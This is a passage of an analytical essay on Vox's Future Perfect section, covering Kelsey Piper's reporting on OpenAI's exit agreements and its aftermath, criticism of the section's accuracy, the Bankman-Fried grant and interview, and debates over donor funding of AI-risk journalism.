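It was difficult to check whether OpenAI had released everyone else, because anyone still under an agreement couldn't say so. Piper was confident that it had released nearly all of them. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed told her it had released them, and many others confirmed it later. Some people who had signed before 2019 received no message but got a release when they asked. Few people announced their release publicly. One who had been released suggested that most former employees didn't want to criticise OpenAI anyway, or to attach their names to a controversy.

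The settlement was weaker on control over equity sales. A spokesperson told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change. That did not rule out excluding someone from sales for refusing to sign or for criticising the company, and Piper wrote that OpenAI should promise not to do either.

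### Letters, complaints and laws

On 4 June, 12 days after OpenAI's message, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, who had both earlier declined to comment. Six signed anonymously. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed.

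The letter's first request almost exactly matches what Piper had revealed, but the letter does not mention Vox. The New York Times reported, in a passage quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, that the group accused OpenAI of using restrictive nondisparagement agreements to stop workers from voicing concerns. Being released from these agreements may have made it easier for some of the former employees to sign under their own names. Kokotajlo had been free to do so since he left, and the group's wider complaint about secrecy didn't depend on Piper's reporting.

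In July the news agency AP (2024) reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, about OpenAI's employee agreements. They argued that the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the commission, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), their lawyer called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report financial wrongdoing. This argument differed from the one about vested equity because a company may not block such reports even if it pays for an employee's silence.

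In their letter to the commission, the whistleblowers mentioned reforms that OpenAI was making "in light of public disclosures" of its contracts, and argued that enforcement was still necessary. They therefore knew about the disclosures, but the letter doesn't show that Piper's stories prompted them to complain.

Some members of Congress cited Piper's reporting in letters to OpenAI. In a letter dated 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators cited the 22 May story and asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They also asked it to give up the power to exclude critics from tender offers, which Piper had said it had not promised to do. In a letter to Altman dated 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) quoted the 17 May story on the lifelong ban, named Piper in a footnote, and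 wrote that OpenAI had dropped the clauses following these revelations.

In his letter of 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley, who had campaigned against restrictive secrecy agreements for a decade, cited the complaint to the commission, the June letter and two Washington Post articles, but not Vox (Grassley, 2024). Piper's reporting came before his letter and may have helped to produce some of what he cited, but that is a much weaker connection than a direct citation.

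OpenAI answered the five senators on 31 July. NDTV (2024) reported that Kwon promised not to enforce nondisparagement agreements unless they were mutual. A spokesperson made a broader claim in a statement to the Press Herald (2024) about Grassley's letter, saying that OpenAI had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees" in May. Kwon did not answer the senators' question about tender offers, and instead repeated that the company had never cancelled vested equity. He also described a hotline for anonymous concerns, but it can't have resulted from the reporting because OpenAI had introduced it in March 2024, two months before the first story.

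The former employees' later intervention in court is less closely connected to the story. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to Fortune, they accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, another signer of the June letter, were among them. The old agreements would have made such a brief risky for anyone who had signed one, so the release probably helped. The dispute was about OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure, which Piper's stories did not cause.

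California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI systems, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from using contracts to stop employees who work on catastrophic risks from reporting serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. OpenAI's exit agreements had made this problem well known before the law passed, but that does not prove the story led to the law. SB 53 also does not give employees a general right to criticise a company in public, the right OpenAI had asked departing staff to give up.

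## How did critics judge the section's accuracy and independence?

One of the earliest detailed criticisms of Future Perfect came from within effective altruism. In *Vox's "Future Perfect" column frequently has flawed journalism*, posted on 26 January 2019, when the section was three months old, kbog (2019) warned other EA Forum users to check its articles before sharing them. The warning excluded Piper, whose work kbog considered "generally valuable".

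### Errors and choices of subject

kbog faulted six articles by Matthews and German Lopez, another Vox writer. The clearest factual complaint was about Matthews's piece on a nuclear near miss in 1995, in which he wrote that a nuclear war would make "much or all of humankind" suddenly vanish. kbog objected that models with realistic numbers of warheads did not predict even billions of deaths.

When another user asked for evidence, kbog cited a study of nuclear winter, the cooling that follows when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. In its most pessimistic case, the United States and Russia each use 10,000 weapons and temperatures fall by as much as 7.5°C. Both countries had far fewer weapons by 2019, so kbog expected a fall of 2 to 3°C. Another user, Denkenberger, who had built a model of the uncertainties, got a similar median but also about a 20% chance that agriculture would collapse.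 That chance makes the death of much of humankind a real possibility, though not the expected result that Matthews described, and neither calculation supports a prediction that all of humankind would die.

kbog gave the most space to an article about whether it would be right to kill Hitler as a baby, which Matthews used to discuss how hard it is to predict the long-run effects of an act. kbog thought he gave individual leaders too much credit for the course of history, and that he treated uncertainty as a reason to give up on judging at all. Aidan O'Gara replied that Matthews had written the opposite. In the article, Matthews says that foiling a nuclear terrorist plot is worthwhile because it saves millions of lives soon, even if nobody knows what follows later. kbog answered that the complaint was about weighing very uncertain outcomes against each other.

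kbog then discovered that Matthews had written the piece in 2015, three years before Future Perfect existed, and that Vox had only updated and republished it. After that, kbog called the six articles "flawed" instead of "poor".

The other four complaints were mostly about what the section chose to cover and what it valued. kbog wrote that Lopez, in an article on Kamala Harris's criminal justice record, assumed that progressive policies were good without checking their effects. An article on Microsoft's $500 million housing plan discussed the company's motives more than the plan's likely results. Another praised Senator Cory Booker's proposal for "baby bonds" because it would narrow the racial wealth gap, but kbog thought poverty in general mattered more. kbog found no obvious mistakes in a review of a book on marijuana, but also no serious connection to effective altruism.

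Several users thought this confused two standards. One, casebash, distinguished bad journalism from journalism that doesn't take an effective altruist's view. Another, JoshYou, said the articles would at worst make poor "intervention reports", which assess how much good a programme does. kbog replied that the section had promised such reports with its slogan, "Finding the best ways to do good". A former co-president of Yale's effective altruism group defended the Booker article, arguing that the United States will spend far more on domestic programmes than on foreign aid, so spending the domestic money well matters a great deal.

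Given the slogan, kbog's complaint about the Microsoft article is fair, since readers needed to know what the plan would achieve. But the dispute over baby bonds is about values, so fact-checking can't settle it. The six articles also don't show that the section was "frequently" flawed, because a critic picked them out. Estimating how often it made mistakes would require checking a random sample of its articles, preferably alongside a sample from a comparable news site.

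Aaron Gertler, another user, conceded that Vox often published more than it could fact-check and that some of its writers weren't very good. He still thought Future Perfect had produced more good journalism on effective altruist causes in a few months than the whole press had before. He would "much prefer" that a journalist new to AI risk start with Piper than with other mass-media articles. Gertler already trusted Piper and did not compare particular articles. His opinion is slightly more persuasive because kbog, who distrusted Vox's political coverage, also made an exception for her.

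Piper also made mistakes in an October 2020 article about the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings don't hold up when other researchers repeat the work. Charles Twardy worked on Replication Markets, one of the projects she described. In *Vox article on Replication & Replication Markets*, Twardy (2020) called her article "a good piece" but listed "two and a half corrections". Piper seemed to have confused his project with the larger programme that funded it, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and she had left out caveats from the blog post she was discussing.

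Reporters make slips like these when they work quickly on an unfamiliar subject, and they didn't spoil the article for a specialist. Her overstatement of the 2022 survey of AI researchers was more serious than anything Twardy found, because it concerned the danger she was warning about.

### The Bankman-Fried grant

In August 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, awarded Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project in 2023. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's best-known donors. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Prosecutors charged him with fraud the next month, and a jury convicted him in 2023 of stealing from customers and investors.

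Two published accounts describe the project differently, and neither mentions AI. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* described the project's subject as "technological and innovation bottlenecks that hamper human progress". According to Anchorage Daily News' *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO* (2022), the money was for reporting on climate change, global poverty and other challenges.

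Future Perfect had spent $14,000, or 7% of the grant, before the bankruptcy. A Vox spokesperson gave that figure to several news outlets in December and said the section would turn over the remaining $186,000 "if and when a restitution fund is created". Mediaite printed that $14,000 had been "suspended", almost certainly an error for "expended", the word in the statement that other outlets received.

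It is unclear whether Vox ever paid the $186,000. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that had accepted a much larger grant from the same foundation, agreed in November 2023 to return the money through the FTX bankruptcy case so that it could go to FTX's customers.

Vox took several weeks to announce its plan. In *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, published on 12 December, Matthews (2022) blamed the collapse partly on "profound philosophical errors" and told readers about the grant. He said that the section kept full editorial control under the grant's terms and was now discussing "the best way to do good" with the money. He argued that simply giving it back was complicated because it might not reach the victims.

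Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* called Matthews's article an "arrogant defense" of effective altruism. That is too harsh, because Matthews also called the movement's culture immature and thought it had helped enable Bankman-Fried. But it was strange to ask about doing good with money that might have been stolen. His practical worry was reasonable while the bankruptcy was unsettled, and Vox could have addressed it by setting the money aside for the customers from the start. A week later, Vox said it would do roughly that.

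Chris Roush, dean of communications at Quinnipiac University, told the Washington Post that news organisations should have investigated Bankman-Fried before accepting his money, since cryptocurrency was volatile and its finances were opaque. Richard Tofel, a veteran media executive, said that nobody at the time seemed to doubt that Bankman-Fried was enormously rich. Future Perfect could have decided that a cryptocurrency fortune was too risky a source of money for journalism, though a small section of a website could hardly have uncovered a fraud that FTX's own investors had missed.

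Soave (2022), in *Did Sam Bankman-Fried's Millions Buy the Media's Loyalty?*, wondered whether Bankman-Fried had thought he was buying goodwill from Vox and the other newsrooms he funded. But the New York Times and the Washington Post, which Soave accused of treating Bankman-Fried gently after the collapse, had taken none of his money. Defector rejected the idea that he had bought anyone's coverage, and objected instead that newsrooms had come to depend on gifts from very rich people. Neither critic named a Future Perfect article that his grant had altered.

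### The message interview

Piper's reporting on Bankman-Fried considerably damaged him. She messaged him on Twitter on 13 November 2022, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and he answered on the 15th. They messaged for more than an hour, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried says 'f\*ck regulators' in wide-ranging interview with Vox* (2022), and Vox published the conversation the next day. He said regulators "make everything worse", and agreed that his efforts to win them over had mostly been public relations. When Piper asked whether FTX had lent out its customers' money, he said what happened was "messier and more organic than that".

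Piper asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". He said yes, adding that it wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot". Futurism quoted him describing talk about ethics as a "dumb game we woke Westerners play".

Many readers took Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange with Piper as a confession that he had never believed in effective altruism. But in *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a discussion on the EA Forum, several people pointed out that Piper had just been asking about his past statements that some acts are wrong even when they serve a good cause. On that reading, he had admitted to pretending that he accepted moral limits on how he did good, but he may still have sincerely wanted to do good. The exchange is too short to show which he meant. He also had strong reasons to shape what people thought of him that week, so his statements are poor evidence of his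 real beliefs.

Hours after Vox published the messages, Bankman-Fried wrote that he had been talking to "a friend" and had not intended them to be public. Piper answered that they weren't friends. The only earlier contact she could find between them was a Zoom interview a few months before, when she was writing about him. At the start of that interview she had explained what "on the record" meant, and he had been politely impatient because he already knew. After the Twitter conversation, she emailed him from her Vox account to say she was writing about what he had told her and to ask him to confirm that the messages came from him. He replied and did not object.

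Her critics on the forum still thought that her casual tone and thumbs-up reactions to some of his messages would have made him feel he was chatting privately. One argued that she never asked permission because she knew he would refuse. Piper had at first written that she thought he was "comfortable with our interview being published", but she withdrew the phrase as "kind of absurd". She instead claimed that he knew he was speaking on the record to a journalist who would quote him. She said she would have reminded most people that their words might appear in print, but was less careful with him because $10 billion was missing and the public needed an explanation.

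The email is good evidence that he knew an article was coming. It doesn't show that he expected Piper to publish long stretches of the conversation, and he had written the messages before she sent it. But he was an experienced interviewee who had spoken to two national newspapers that week, and he hadn't asked for confidentiality. He had good reason to know the rules, and Piper did not break them. Her critics have a better case that the rules are too weak, and she partly agreed. She said she would support a norm requiring journalists to warn people explicitly before quoting them.

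Some users had expected more loyalty from Piper as a fellow effective altruist, but she wrote, "It is not my job to protect EA." In 2019 she had promised that Future Perfect would report in detail on any fraud at GiveWell. In her interview, she applied the same principle to a donor while Vox still held most of his money.

It was not a hard test of independence, however, because FTX had already failed, reporters everywhere were pursuing Bankman-Fried, and he had nothing left to give. Questioning his business while he was still rich and admired would have been a harder test. Future Perfect's writers might have been inclined to trust him even without the grant, because the section shared his view of which problems mattered most.

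Vox did disclose Bankman-Fried's grant in the programme notes for *Can effective altruism be redeemed?*, a January 2023 podcast in which Sigal Samuel questioned Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, about the movement's need for reform. Readers can learn about a financial conflict from such a disclosure, but not how far the writers' sympathies affected their judgement.

### Did donors manufacture the fear of AI?

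Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argues more broadly that a few rich donors connected with effective altruism paid for hundreds of organisations that warn of extinction from AI, and that journalists repeated the warnings without mentioning who funded them. The donors she named in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* were Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer; and Bankman-Fried.

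David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, went further in November 2025. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said had spent $1 billion on propaganda. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he was still making the charge in April 2026, after he had left that post and started a political action committee on AI.

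In *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, another discussion on the EA Forum, an Open Philanthropy employee accepted that the organisation had spent "nearly half a billion dollars" on AI over eight years, counting some of its broader work on existential risk. It is much harder to show that the money made the public afraid of AI. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways, including how freely people can criticise technology, that the gap can't measure the effect of American philanthropy.

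Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. Weiss-Blatt's own article offers another explanation for the headlines. A Guardian journalist told his followers that a piece on the worst that AI could do had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best. Editors who want readers would have a reason to publish frightening stories even without donors.

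The charge fits Future Perfect poorly. Of the donors Weiss-Blatt names, only Bankman-Fried's foundation appears among the section's known funders. Its grant equaled 0.02% of the $1 billion and came almost four years after Piper's explainer on AI, which Vox published while the Rockefeller Foundation was paying for the section. Animal Charity Evaluators, another of the section's funders, has nothing to do with AI. Weiss-Blatt also quotes Piper in Freethink to support her own account. Piper had said on a podcast that effective altruists overlapped from early on with rationalists, members of a related movement that had worried about AI for longer, which is the sort of background Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to give.

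The movement could still influence the section's articles without paying for them. In 2022 Piper took one of her main arguments from Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy. Weiss-Blatt recommends that reporters ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. Those questions are worth asking about Cotra's argument, but the answers wouldn't show whether it was right.

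Weiss-Blatt also accuses effective altruists of hiding their interest in AI. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she collects old forum posts in which prominent members advise talking about poverty in public and leaving AI for later. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Those posts are good evidence that some members wanted to recruit this way. But Future Perfect covered AI risk from its first month, and poverty would have been a poor topic for drawing people in because it attracted fewer readers.

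Reports of donors paying for AI journalism mostly concern other newsrooms. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms for several months. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, among Tarbell's funders. In December 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI had complained to NBC News about a story by a Tarbell fellow. The story described OpenAI's legal threats against its nonprofit critics, and the groups it mentioned included the Future of Life Institute. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

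OpenAI objected to who had paid the reporter but did not dispute the facts in the story. Tarbell said it never directs what its fellows cover, and people at several host newsrooms said their own editors supervised the work. Tani thought that the fellows had produced real scoops but that editors should hesitate to accept reporters paid by a group with a point of view. The Verge, a technology site that Vox Media owned at the time, had taken a series of fellows. That connects Future Perfect's parent company to the fellowships, but it isn't evidence that the fellowships paid for anything in Future Perfect.

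### The opposite complaint

In August 2025, three months before Sacks's attack, Silverman (2025) criticized Piper from the left for being too kind to the technology industry. In *A Losing "Argument"*, an article in The Nation about the magazine she had just joined, he described her work for Future Perfect as "a series of tech-boosting columns" but named none of them. The description doesn't fit her articles on AI or her exposure of OpenAI's exit agreements, though it fits the section's coverage of plant-based meat somewhat better.

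Silverman and Sacks both judged the people around Piper more than her writing. Both mention Moskovitz, one as a backer of The Argument and the other as a funder of fear about AI. Silverman sees effective altruism as suiting the rich because it leaves their wealth alone, while Sacks objects that the same rich people want to regulate his industry. Piper's views also gave each side something to dislike, since she generally welcomed technology and economic growth but thought AI might kill everyone. Skeptics can hear a writer's belief that AI will be extraordinarily powerful as promotion, while people who sell AI can hear it as alarmism. Criticism from two opposing camps doesn't prove that she was balanced.

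Critics have better evidence of boosterism in a different part of Vox. In December 2025 The Real News Network attacked The Case for Growth, a new Vox section paid for by the foundation of John Arnold, a billionaire who sits on Meta's board. Bryan Walsh, who also worked on Future Perfect, had written in the section that AI might be how people find new ideas. The critic credited Vox with naming the funder at the end of every article, but wanted it to explain what Arnold and Meta stood to gain from the policies the section favoured. The same standard is sensible for Future Perfect, because a donor's name means little to readers who don't know the donor's interests.

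Another common complaint about writing on AI risk is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, makes this objection to this way of thinking in general and doesn't name Vox or Piper. Adelstein's impression, for which he cited no survey, is that most people worry mainly about cheating, bias and jobs. If he is right, the warnings have not drawn the public's attention away from present harms.
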